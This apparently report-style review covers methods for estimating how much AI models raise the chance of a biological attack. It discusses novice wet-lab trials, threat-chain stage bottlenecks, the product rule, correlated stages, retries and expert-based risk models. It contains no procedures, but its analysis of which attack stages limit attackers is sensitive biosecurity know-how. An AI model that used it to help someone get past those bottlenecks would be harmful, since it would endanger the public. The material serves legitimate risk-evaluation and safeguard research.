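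Experts can estimate the difficulty of stages that few attackers have ever reached. But they may underestimate how hard a routine step is for someone who has never done it, and nobody can check their estimates without a trial.

In a trial, the results of the group without a model show which stage is hardest, and comparing the two groups shows how much the model helps at that stage. But if participants must complete the stages in order, those who fail early never attempt the later ones. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend splitting the work into independent segments so that a participant who fails one can still attempt the next. Like OpenAI's separate tasks, however, such segments can't show whether people can build on their own earlier work.

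### The dispute over hands-on skill

The main disagreement about the limiting stage is over how much tacit knowledge matters. If novices fail because they lack practical skill, written tests overstate the risk, since a model could answer every question correctly and its user could still be unable to do the work. High scores on those tests are stronger evidence of risk if good instructions and persistence can make up for inexperience.

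Peppin and colleagues take the first view. They argue that finding information is usually an early stage, after which an attacker still needs specialist training, equipment, materials and a deep understanding of laboratory methods. They cite Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 work on past weapons programmes to show that expertise, organisation and staff are important. They also quote Soviet weapons researchers on how complicated it was to produce a new strain of bacteria, even with state support. Some estimates they cite suggest that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

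This evidence has limits. State programmes often wanted large arsenals or improved agents, so their difficulties may not apply to a small group planning a smaller attack with a known agent. An estimate of how many people have a skill doesn't show how long everyone else would take to learn it. And in 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected information from a language model to success at the later, physical stages, so they could show that those stages had been hard in the past but not how hard they would be for someone with a model.

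In a December 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. Their main example was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also drew on earlier efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identified the elements that make a technical project succeed and argued that a language model can put them into words. They questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

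The explosives case is good evidence that a determined person can master difficult practical work. But it is only one case, chosen because the person succeeded. Making a chemical is also different from keeping living cells healthy and uncontaminated. The conversations with models can show that a model describes the steps correctly, but not that a novice could follow them.

Brent and McKelvey respond to the historical evidence by arguing that much of the knowledge experts call tacit can be put into words. Peppin and colleagues wrote a year earlier, so they don't address that argument directly, but their position implies that correct instructions cover only part of the work of making and releasing an agent, which must happen before anyone is harmed. Their main disagreement is about how often a novice with good instructions would succeed in a realistic amount of time. Past programmes can't settle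 this because their scientists had no language models, and neither can conversations with a model, which involve no laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question with 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no methods. Participants had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could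 try each task as often as they liked.

Five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using materials chosen for safety. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately (pipetting), keep cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence. The researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants who failed at cloning could still attempt it.

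Only 4 people with models (5.2%) and 5 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models help.

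The results by task are more informative. For most tasks, the paper gives the difference and the ratio between the two groups' success rates, which together determine the rates below. The last column shows the rates the researchers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Assumed in planning: internet only / with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | – |
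| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 53% / 58% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 58.5% / 85.5% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 42% / 63% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% / 40.4% |

Models seem to have helped most with cell culture. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). Both p-values come from one-sided tests that weren't corrected for testing several tasks, so they are suggestive at best.

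After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which lets weak evidence from one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the pooled model gives weight to the better results on the other tasks.

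The upper limit of 2.62 is evidence against claims that mid-2025 models made novices many times more capable at the bench. But we can learn little about the hardest task from an average over all of them. For example, 78% of people could pipette accurately without a model, so even perfect help could have multiplied the success rate on that task by only 1.29.

### Which task was the hardest

The trial is itself a chain of tasks, and which one held people back most depends on which tasks and which group we consider. RNA measurement had the lowest success rate, but participants could not start it until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. Among the core tasks, virus production had the lowest rate in the internet-only group, and cloning had the lowest in the group with models.

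However, participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so only 42 people in the internet-only group and 53 in the other group qualified. Of those, 21% and 26% succeeded at virus production, which makes cloning the hardest core task in both groups. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because people who had succeeded at cell culture were probably more skilled than average and had less time left. The safest conclusion is that cloning and virus production were both much harder than cell culture.

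Models therefore helped most clearly with the easiest core task and gave no measurable benefit in cloning. This pattern would explain why more people with models succeeded at cell culture but no more of them completed the sequence. Help with an easy task can still matter when time is short. About half of the gap between the groups in virus production arises because more people with models qualified to attempt it.

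The planning figures are a rare check on how well experts can predict the limiting stage. The researchers based them on pilot simulations and also consulted experts. They wrongly assumed that cloning would be the easiest of the three core tasks and that models would help with it most. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. These predictions were also far too high.

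Hong and colleagues add that cell culture proved much easier than anticipated, although the 53% success rate they assumed when planning the study was close to the 55% of the internet-only group who succeeded. The result is more surprising to anyone who thought novices couldn't learn this kind of work alone. Scientists usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor, which this group didn't have.

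That result supports Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge but not their emphasis on language models, because most people who succeeded with a model could probably have succeeded without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some skills that are hard to put into words may be fairly easy to learn from a video.

The cloning result doesn't clearly support either side. People with models requested their first materials sooner, but they didn't request the correct materials any sooner, because the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. A good written test could have caught these errors of information. Newer models may avoid them, as GPT-5 and two later models did on a related design task in the RAND study by Brady, Lee and colleagues. Most of the 2025 trial took place before GPT-5 came out on 7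 August, so its cloning result may already be out of date.

Participants may also have failed to make full use of the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and the people who used models most did not do significantly better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

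The trial provides little evidence about whether laboratory work is the limiting stage of an attack. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which Peppin and colleagues count among the main barriers, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. The results show which parts of production are hard for someone who already has everything else.

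### The Los Alamos pilot and the lack of newer trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a job that takes three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. Each person could make two attempts.

On the first attempt, nine of the ten passed the first day, only four of those nine passed the second, and all four passed the third. The second day therefore held participants back most, which a single score for the whole procedure would have hidden. Three people with the model and one without it finished the first attempt. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without had finished all three days, but the final test found the protein in samples from only three of the four and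 two of the three. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck. The results are consistent with some uplift, but one person's luck could account for the final difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy. They recommend choosing work that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement. But so few people finished the task in the Boston trial that its main comparison was very imprecise. If 12% of people pass a task without a model, a trial needs about 125 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Trials are therefore least precise at the hard stages, where evaluators most need a clear answer.

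Recording progress within each task helps with this problem. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets ahead at one step usually stays ahead at the next. Still, it suggests that models helped people start and make progress even when they didn't finish.

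Intermediate measures can also be misleading. In virus production, 18% of the group with models met the standard for success, but only 13% met the standard for a milestone that was supposed to be easier. The researchers had lowered the success standard after the trial, before they knew who was in which group, because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. An evaluator who assumed people had to reach the milestone before they could succeed would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where they were failing.

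Watching people work can also reveal obstacles that scores don't show. While preparing the Los Alamos trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech. It often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers suggest using large laboratory trials to find exactly where models help, then turning those points into tests that evaluators can run on every new model. The trial results would be a better basis for choosing test questions than a guess about the bottleneck, although the guess might need checking again as models change.

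Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using models released in 2026, although developers have tested newer models in written planning trials. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists meeting complained that studies shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022. The wet-lab evidence is less dated than that, but Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

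### When technology moves the obstacle

A stage can also become easier because someone else, or a machine, does the work. Buying DNA from a supplier has replaced much laboratory skill. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the price fell from about $10 per unit of sequence in 2000 to less than 10 cents, though the decline has since mostly levelled off. The obstacle has partly moved from making the DNA to getting a supplier to accept the order.

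Automated laboratories could do the same for other kinds of work. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment. The Federation of American Scientists warns that combining such laboratories with AI that plans experiments could remove the need for advanced skills and physical access to a laboratory. A novice's poor technique would then matter much less. The hard parts would be writing instructions that the machines can follow, recognising a bad result, and passing the provider's checks. A trial that measured how well people pipette would test a skill that this attacker doesn't need.

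There is little evidence yet about how far this has gone. Cloud laboratories can run entire experiments only to a limited extent, and in 2024 Peppin and colleagues knew of no public experiments on using AI to misdirect an automated laboratory.

Biological design tools affect different stages. Qureshi and colleagues argue that new technology can make some steps easier and let an attacker bypass others. ESM3, for example, lets a user test thousands of protein variants on a computer much faster than in a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues are more doubtful about such tools in general. They cite studies in which protein structures predicted by the biological model AlphaFold worked less well for drug design than structures determined by experiment. If predictions are unreliable, a tool may reduce the number of laboratory tests needed but can't remove the testing stage. The two papers agree more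 than their conclusions suggest. Qureshi and colleagues accept that a novice with a design tool and an unrestricted language model would still lack a laboratory and materials, so physical access could become the limiting stage on their account too.

A threat chain based on past attacks can't reflect these changes. It shows what stopped earlier attackers, who had older tools, and it has no stage for newer work such as instructing an automated laboratory. It may also include stages that an attacker can now skip. The Federation of American Scientists cautions against assuming that today's bottlenecks will last or that a model's impressive answers will translate into real ability.

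Evaluators can allow for new routes by listing who or what could do the work at each stage, such as the attacker, a hired laboratory, a machine or software. An attacker can choose the easiest available route, so that route determines how hard the stage is. A model that opened a new route could therefore make the stage much easier without improving anyone's laboratory technique. Evaluators could test for this with a harmless project in which participants choose between doing the work themselves and sending instructions to an automated laboratory that has agreed to take part.

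## Combining stage results into one probability of success

An evaluator who knows how hard each stage is still has to work out how likely the whole attack is to succeed. The usual method is to multiply the stages' probabilities. This works only if each figure is the probability of completing that stage given that all the earlier ones succeeded, and most stage tests measure something else.

### The product rule

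Suppose 1,000 attackers start on the same plan. Of these, 900 complete the first stage, and 270 of those 900 complete the second. The chance of passing both is 27%, which is the 90% who passed the first stage multiplied by the 30% of them who then passed the second. Continuing in the same way gives the product rule:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first stage succeeds, and each later p is conditional on success at all the earlier stages. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of overall success even if the stages aren't independent, because each one describes only the people who succeeded at every earlier stage. Public health researchers use the same rule. *A Risk Assessment of Antibiotic Pan-Drug-Resistance in the UK* multiplies the chance that fully drug-resistant bacteria emerge, the chance that they persist if they emerge, and the chance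 that they spread if they emerge and persist.

Multiplying stage success rates gives the wrong result unless each rate is measured only among people who completed the earlier stages. In the Boston trial of novices, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture and 12% at virus production, which only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt. Multiplying 55% by 12% gives 6.6%, about half the share who completed both tasks, because the 12% is a share of the whole group, including everyone who failed at cell culture. The correct second number is 21%, the success rate among those who had succeeded at cell culture.

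Tests that give everyone correct starting material also measure the wrong rate, because an attacker has to continue with their own earlier work.

An invented attack has five stages, with conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their product, the overall chance of success, is 3.2%. The table shows how different kinds of help from a model would change that figure.

| Effect of the model | Overall chance | Ratio to the original |
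|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 1 |
| First stage rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 3.6% | 1.11 |
| Second stage rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.3% | 1.33 |
| Second stage doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 | 6.5% | 2 |
| Every stage improves by a tenth of its value | 5.2% | 1.61 |

A gain of 10 percentage points at the second stage raises the overall chance of success by three times as much as the same gain at the first. In the last row, increasing the chance of success at every stage by a tenth raises the overall chance by 61%. At the second stage, that is a rise from 30% to 33%, and a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A model could therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed without evaluators finding a clear effect at any stage.

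People often say a threat chain is only as strong as its weakest link, which is partly right because the hardest stage limits the overall chance of success. This attack can't succeed more than 30% of the time unless the second stage gets easier. But doubling the fourth stage's probability from 0.5 to 1.0 doubles the overall chance, just as doubling the second stage's does. Hard stages matter more mainly because their probabilities have more room to rise.

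### When the same people pass every stage

Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, and those who have more of these at one stage usually have more at the next. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of five stages, and the other half have a 0.2 chance. An evaluator who tests each stage on a new sample of attackers will find an average success rate of 0.5 and multiply the five averages to get an overall chance of 3.1%. But the stronger half complete the attack 32.8% of the time and the weaker half almost never do, so the true figure is 16.4%, more than five times as high.

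The product rule still holds if the evaluator uses conditional probabilities. Half the attackers pass the first stage. Four in five of those who pass are strong, so 68% of this group pass the second stage. The pass rates at the remaining three stages are 76%, 79% and 80%, and multiplying all five rates gives a 16.4% probability of success.

Stage averages can also hide which people a model helps. If the model raises the weak half's chance from 0.2 to 0.3 at every stage, each average rises to 0.55 and the product of the averages rises from 3.1% to 5.0%, but the true probability of success rises only from 16.4% to 16.5%. If the model instead raises the strong half's chance from 0.8 to 0.9, each average still rises to 0.55, but the true probability rises to 29.5%. An evaluator therefore needs stage results broken down by skill, which a trial that excludes trained people can't provide.

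Correlation between stages can also make separate tests overstate the risk. Suppose attackers have a 90% chance of obtaining one agent but a 10% chance of formulating it, and these chances are reversed for a second agent. If half of the attackers choose each agent, the average success rate is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But every attacker's actual chance of completing both stages is 9%.

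Without information about how the stages are related, their average probabilities of success allow a very wide range of overall probabilities. For example, if five stages each average 0.5, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

The best remedy is to model whatever the stages have in common. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treated the stages as independent for an actor of a given power, then let power vary between actors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, offers a more general version that uses Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modeller adds skill as a "common parent" with an arrow to each of them. The modeller then calculates the probability of success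 separately for each level of skill and averages the results, which gives the correct 16.4% in the example.

They suggest using copulas when several steps seem related but nobody can identify the cause. Copulas are mathematical functions that make outcomes tend to occur together without changing any step's own probability. For simplicity, they left the more advanced methods out of their application to cyberattacks, the only area in which they have tested the approach in depth. They also didn't model the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack as it becomes easier, though they recognise the connection.

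Disagreement between experts affects the calculation in the same way as differences between attackers. If one expert puts all five stages at 0.8 and another puts them all at 0.2, averaging their estimates at each stage and then multiplying gives 3.1%, while multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 16.4%. Murray and colleagues use the second method. Each run of their simulation takes every estimate from a single expert, so one expert's estimates are never multiplied by another's. Because the two methods can give such different results, evaluators should always report which one they used.

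### Retries and alternative routes

An attacker who fails at a stage may be able to try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Quantitative Assessment of the Risk of Introduction of Brucellosis From Ethiopia* uses the same formula to calculate the chance that a shipment of animals includes an infected one.

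In the hypothetical attack, three tries at the second stage instead of one would raise the chance of completing that stage from 0.3 to 0.66, and the overall chance of success from 3.2% to 7.1%. Doubling the chance of success on a single try would raise the stage's chance less, to 0.6.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is often false. Suppose the average of 0.3 comes from half the attackers having a 0.6 chance on each try and the other half having no chance because they lack something essential. Three tries then raise the average to 0.47, not the 0.66 that the formula gives. Repeated attempts help attackers who were unlucky or who learn from a mistake, but not those who keep making the same one.

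The overall chance also depends on whether an attacker who fails can retry that stage or must restart the whole plan. With ten tries at each stage, someone in the invented attack would succeed about 96% of the time. With ten tries at the whole plan, the chance would be only 28%. The 96% figure holds only if the attacker notices each failure before moving on and has enough time, money and secrecy to continue. A model that helped people recognise a bad result could therefore raise the overall chance considerably without improving their first attempts. An evaluator could test for this by asking participants to judge whether work on a harmless stand-in had succeeded.

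If any one of several independent routes is enough to complete a stage, the stage fails only when they all fail, so its chance of success is one minus the product of the routes' chances of failure. Three routes with chances of success of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give the stage a chance of about 0.5. Murray and colleagues call this an OR gate, as opposed to an AND gate, where the attacker must complete every step.

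They add a third type, the CHOICE gate, for routes that exclude one another. An attacker who could take only one of the three routes would have a 0.3 chance with the best one, or 0.2 on average if they chose at random. Treating a choice as an OR gate would overstate the stage's chance by at least two-thirds. Many real cases fall between an OR gate and a CHOICE gate, because a failed first route can use up money or attract the police without making a second route impossible.

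A common mistake is to calculate the chance of each complete attack separately and then combine the results, even though the attacks share stages. Suppose the invented attack has two independent routes through its second stage, each with a 0.3 chance of success. The chance of passing that stage is then 0.51, and the overall chance is 5.5%. Combining two complete attacks of 3.2% each with an OR gate would instead give 6.4%, because it counts a second attempt at all the other stages too. Murray and colleagues avoid this by calculating shared steps directly.

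Their printed formula for the AND gate has a mistake that anyone reusing it should correct. It raises each step's probability to the power of 1 if the step occurred and 0 if it didn't. Any number to the power of 0 is 1, so a step that didn't occur counts as a certain success. The OR formula, which has the same structure, is correct, and so is the plain product they use later for a complete path.

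Modellers also sensibly leave out steps that would be useful but aren't necessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason an earlier step has already covered. Including either kind would multiply the product by another number below 1 and make the attack look harder than it is. The modellers don't allow for routes that nobody thought of, which also makes the attack look harder than it is. They acknowledge this and say they left the allowance out for simplicity.

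To save experts' time, they also take a riskier shortcut and don't estimate how much AI would improve a step whose probability is already above 85%. This is reasonable for a single step, since even perfect help would multiply its probability by at most about 1.18. But perfect help with five steps that each start at 85% would multiply the overall probability by about 2.25.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

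All these rules need probabilities as inputs, but evaluations usually produce marks. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* shows what can happen when someone substitutes one for the other. Walsh compares the probability of each step in pairs of scenarios, one without AI and one with it. To isolate the effect on probability, he assumes that both attacks would do equal harm. The comparison is easy to follow because both scenarios have the same steps. If AI could replace a step or make it unnecessary, a step-by-step comparison would no longer work.

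In the first version, Walsh wrote that the data needed to quantify the comparison were not available. The June version takes its numbers from OpenAI's accuracy scores. The resulting overall chance of success was 0.005 without GPT-4 and 0.017 with it.

The simulation drew each stage's score separately, so the average overall probability of success should be close to the product of the average scores. Averages of about 3.5 out of 10 at every stage without GPT-4 and 4.4 with it would give Walsh's two figures. Multiplying across five stages turns a gain of less than one point per stage into a more than threefold increase in the overall probability. It also magnifies any random difference between the groups, so that increase is no more reliable than the scores behind it, which did not differ significantly.

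Drawing the scores separately also discards information about how each participant's scores correlate. One simulated attacker might combine an expert's answer on acquisition with a different person's answer on release. Multiplying each participant's five scores together before averaging would have preserved the tendency of able people to do well at every stage, although the answers would still have been about five different agents.

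The simulated results also vary mainly because participants' scores varied, so they show how much attackers might differ from one another, not how uncertain the gap between 0.005 and 0.017 is. To estimate that uncertainty, an analyst would have to resample the participants, repeat the whole calculation many times and count how often the gap disappeared.

Walsh also uses his own judgement to rate an unskilled attacker's chance of success at each stage. He rates ideation high, delivery medium, and acquisition, production and weaponisation low. These ratings fit badly with his simulation. If "low" meant 5%, the three low stages alone would reduce the overall chance to 0.000125, far below the simulation's 0.005.

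It also isn't clear how he reached the ratings. In the June version, he judges that acquisition needs little time, money, knowledge or equipment and faces medium safeguards, and he rates the chance of success low. In the first version, he makes the same five judgements about obtaining biological data but rates the chance high. There may be a good reason for rating the two stages differently, but he doesn't give one in the tables. He describes the entries as notional, and an evaluator should treat them that way.

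Readers won't mistake a category like "medium" for a measurement, but categories miss small gains spread over many stages. Walsh suggests that AI's effects would be worrying if they moved a stage up a category. An improvement of a tenth at every stage might not move any stage up a category, but it would raise the overall chance of success by 61%.

### Why one biological chain has no numerical floor

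In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set out to find the minimum level of danger at which every developer would have to strengthen its safeguards. For biology, they began with six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. They define each stage's probability as conditional on success at the earlier stages, so they are right that multiplying the six probabilities gives the exact probability of overall success.

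They also estimate the probabilities separately for each of four types of attacker, from a novice with basic scientific training to a state programme. This accounts for much of the correlation between stages, since a team that can manage one difficult stage can probably manage the next. It would account for all of it only if experts estimated each stage by picturing the teams that had completed the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues say it is an open question whether experts do this.

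Their model treats acquisition and delivery as OR gates because an attacker may have several ways to do each. They argue that giving either stage a single small probability understates the risk. This is true if that probability covers only one route. But an expert asked for the chance of acquiring an agent by any means has already considered the alternatives, and adding an OR gate to that answer would count them twice.

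The list of stages has other problems. Anterola and colleagues derive it mainly from OpenAI's five stages but include no stage for magnification, so the product may leave out one of the main obstacles. They add a stage for enhancement, even though their core scenario for the lower threshold involves a novice with a known agent, who wouldn't need it. Screening of orders appears as a barrier under both acquisition and evasion, so if experts considered it both times, the product would include it twice. Applying Murray and colleagues' rules for choosing steps would fix the last two problems.

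Their argument about bottlenecks holds for absolute changes in the chance of success, but they propose to state the floor as a ratio. They say that even very large uplift at the stages that depend on information may not raise the overall chance substantially while the physical stages remain very hard. If the rest of the chain has a 0.1% chance of success, doubling ideation from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the total only from 0.04% to 0.08%. But the total has still doubled, and a doubling is the example they give for the floor. They borrowed it from a signal that Anthropic uses in its trials.

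They require the uplift to be concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery so that gains in ideation don't trigger the floor. They call ideation and enhancement already saturated, and explain that gains at those stages would leave the overall chance unchanged. That would be true if attackers already succeeded at those stages almost every time. But a test is saturated when models score near the top of it, which is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed. They also found in their own review that tests related to enhancement are not yet saturated.

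Using Anthropic's signal creates another problem, because it is based on scores rather than the chance of success. Anthropic reports that people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on written protocols as people without it. The chance of success could far more than double if the higher scores came from removing fatal errors, or stay the same if every protocol still had one.

They conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often attackers succeed at each stage, so experts have to imagine how a hypothetical attacker would do without AI. Careful questioning can make those judgements more consistent, but there are no past attacks to check them against.

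Existing studies can't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues want estimates that cover the full chain, give a figure for each stage, compare it with an explicit baseline and have support across companies. RAND's trial had a baseline group but scored whole plans rather than each stage. Anthropic's trials come close to the full chain but cover only laboratory work, and outsiders can't repeat them. Anterola and colleagues found no test that could serve as an indicator for delivery. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on better methods, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling.

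In cybersecurity, evaluators can measure the probability of success directly by letting a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated company network. In one such test with 32 steps, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both models completed an average of 22 steps, although the two Mythos figures may come from different rounds of testing. Treating 22 out of 32 as the chance of passing each step would give about a 6-in-a-million chance of finishing, far below the observed rates. Evaluators can't safely test a whole biological attack this way, though they can run complete workflows with harmless organisms.

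They don't set a floor, but they describe what one might look like. Analysts would simulate the uncertainty in every stage and act if the 90th percentile of the overall uplift ratio exceeded the chosen level. This rule is cautious, but uncertainty alone can trigger it. Suppose experts' best guess is that a model gives no help at any of the six stages, and they are 90% sure that each stage's ratio lies between about 0.6 and 1.6. If their errors are independent, the 90th percentile for the whole chain is about 2.6, which would exceed a threshold of 2. The separate requirement for significant uplift at the physical stages would prevent this false alarm, but there is no evidence yet for that part.

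### Small errors over many steps

With five or six stages, modest errors can make a large difference. If each of five estimates is 50% too high, their product is 7.6 times too high. If the errors are independent and typically about that size, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises SaferAI's method, in which modellers fit a probability distribution to experts' estimates and run a simulation that carries the uncertainty through to the final figure. The resulting range can still be wrong if all the experts make the same mistake.

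Dividing a stage into many small steps makes the problem worse. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, apply the product rule within the build stage. They ask a model for instructions, split the answer into steps, and multiply the steps' estimated chances of success. To avoid using human graders, they convert each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the 20 most similar items in a set with known results, and base the estimate on those results. They checked the technique on ordinary academic and technical questions, where its predictions were significantly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

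Kim and Potluri then tested a small open model, a version of Llama 3 with weakened safeguards. For instructions about a biological agent, their method gave a 1.18% chance of success, while two raters with PhD-level training put it at 16.5%, 14 times as high. For a chemical agent, the method gave 0.82% and the raters 0.5%. Kim and Potluri present the comparison as indirect support for their method, but the support is weak because the raters thought the biological instructions 33 times as likely to work as the chemical ones, while the method gave them similar chances. The comparison also doesn't show which figures are closer to the truth, because the raters' figures are only two people's judgement.

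A small disagreement about each step is enough to produce a gap of that size. If the biological instructions had 20 steps, an average chance of success of 80% per step would give about the method's figure, and 91% would give about the raters' figure. Few experts could say with confidence whether 80% or 91% is right for a step they have only read about.

Kim and Potluri claim that the method is robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities causes an error of only about 1% in the final score. Their derivation covers only the error from replacing steps of varying difficulty with their average. In that case, deviations above and below the average cancel by definition, leaving a small second-order error.

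Even that error grows with the number of steps, because in their formula it is roughly half the sum of the squared relative deviations. Two steps, one 10% above the average and one 10% below, give an error of 1%, as they say. Twenty steps that each deviate by 10% give an error of about 10%. The 1% figure can hold for a long protocol only if the 10% is the combined deviation of all the steps, and then each of 20 steps could deviate by only about 2%.

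More importantly, the derivation doesn't cover estimates that are all wrong in the same direction, which is the more likely problem when one automatic method produces them all. If each of 20 estimates is 10% higher than the true probability, their product is 6.7 times too high. If each is 10% too low, the product is about an eighth of the true value. Independent errors of around 10% would partly cancel, but the product would still typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

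The score also depends on how many steps a model divides its instructions into. Ten steps with an 80% chance of success each give an overall chance of 11%. If a more careful model divides the same work into 20 steps and each still gets 80%, the overall chance falls to 1.2%. Detailed instructions are usually more useful to a novice, but this method would make them look much safer. Smaller steps should in principle get higher probabilities, but an estimate based on similar exam questions won't necessarily reflect a step's size.

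Kim and Potluri describe the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They assume that the attacker can't check facts, ask follow-up questions or compare several answers, all of which would raise the chance of success. They also assume that correct information is enough to succeed, which makes success look too likely because it ignores the practical difficulty of the work. Nobody knows which of these opposing errors is larger. The score covers only the build stage, although the attack could also fail at the model's other stages, such as procurement and deployment.

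They argue that the score is still reliable for comparing safeguards because, like any product of probabilities, it rises when a step's probability rises. But a safeguard that made a model's answers vaguer could raise the score by reducing the number of steps, even if the answers became less useful. To make such comparisons fair, an evaluator could fix a list of necessary steps in advance, as Anthropic did with its critical-failure gates, and judge every answer against that list.

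## From one attempt to annual risk, and whether breaking the question up helps

Estimating the annual risk of an attack takes more than an accurate chance of success for one attempt. Suppose a plan works 3% of the time. It would succeed about once every 330 years if people tried it once a decade, but about once every three years if they tried it ten times a year. An analyst therefore also has to estimate several things that lists of technical stages mostly leave out: how many people could try, how many of them would, how often something stops them, and how much harm follows a success.

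In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates all four for a single scenario. In it, a lone attacker makes a virus and causes an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. "Lone" covers groups of up to five people who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. The scenario excludes larger groups, governments and agents that don't spread from person to person, so a low estimate would not mean that biological weapons as a whole pose little risk.

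### Six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × damage

Actors are people with enough money to buy the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus under good conditions. Operational success is the share of those who could also obtain what they need, avoid the police and release the virus. Radicalisation is the yearly rate at which people make a serious attempt, meaning at least a month of effort. Escalation is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and damage is the number of deaths if it does. The table gives Righetti's central estimates for the world without further help from AI, with his 90% ranges in brackets.

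| Parameter | Biologists with wet-lab PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
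| Escalation | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

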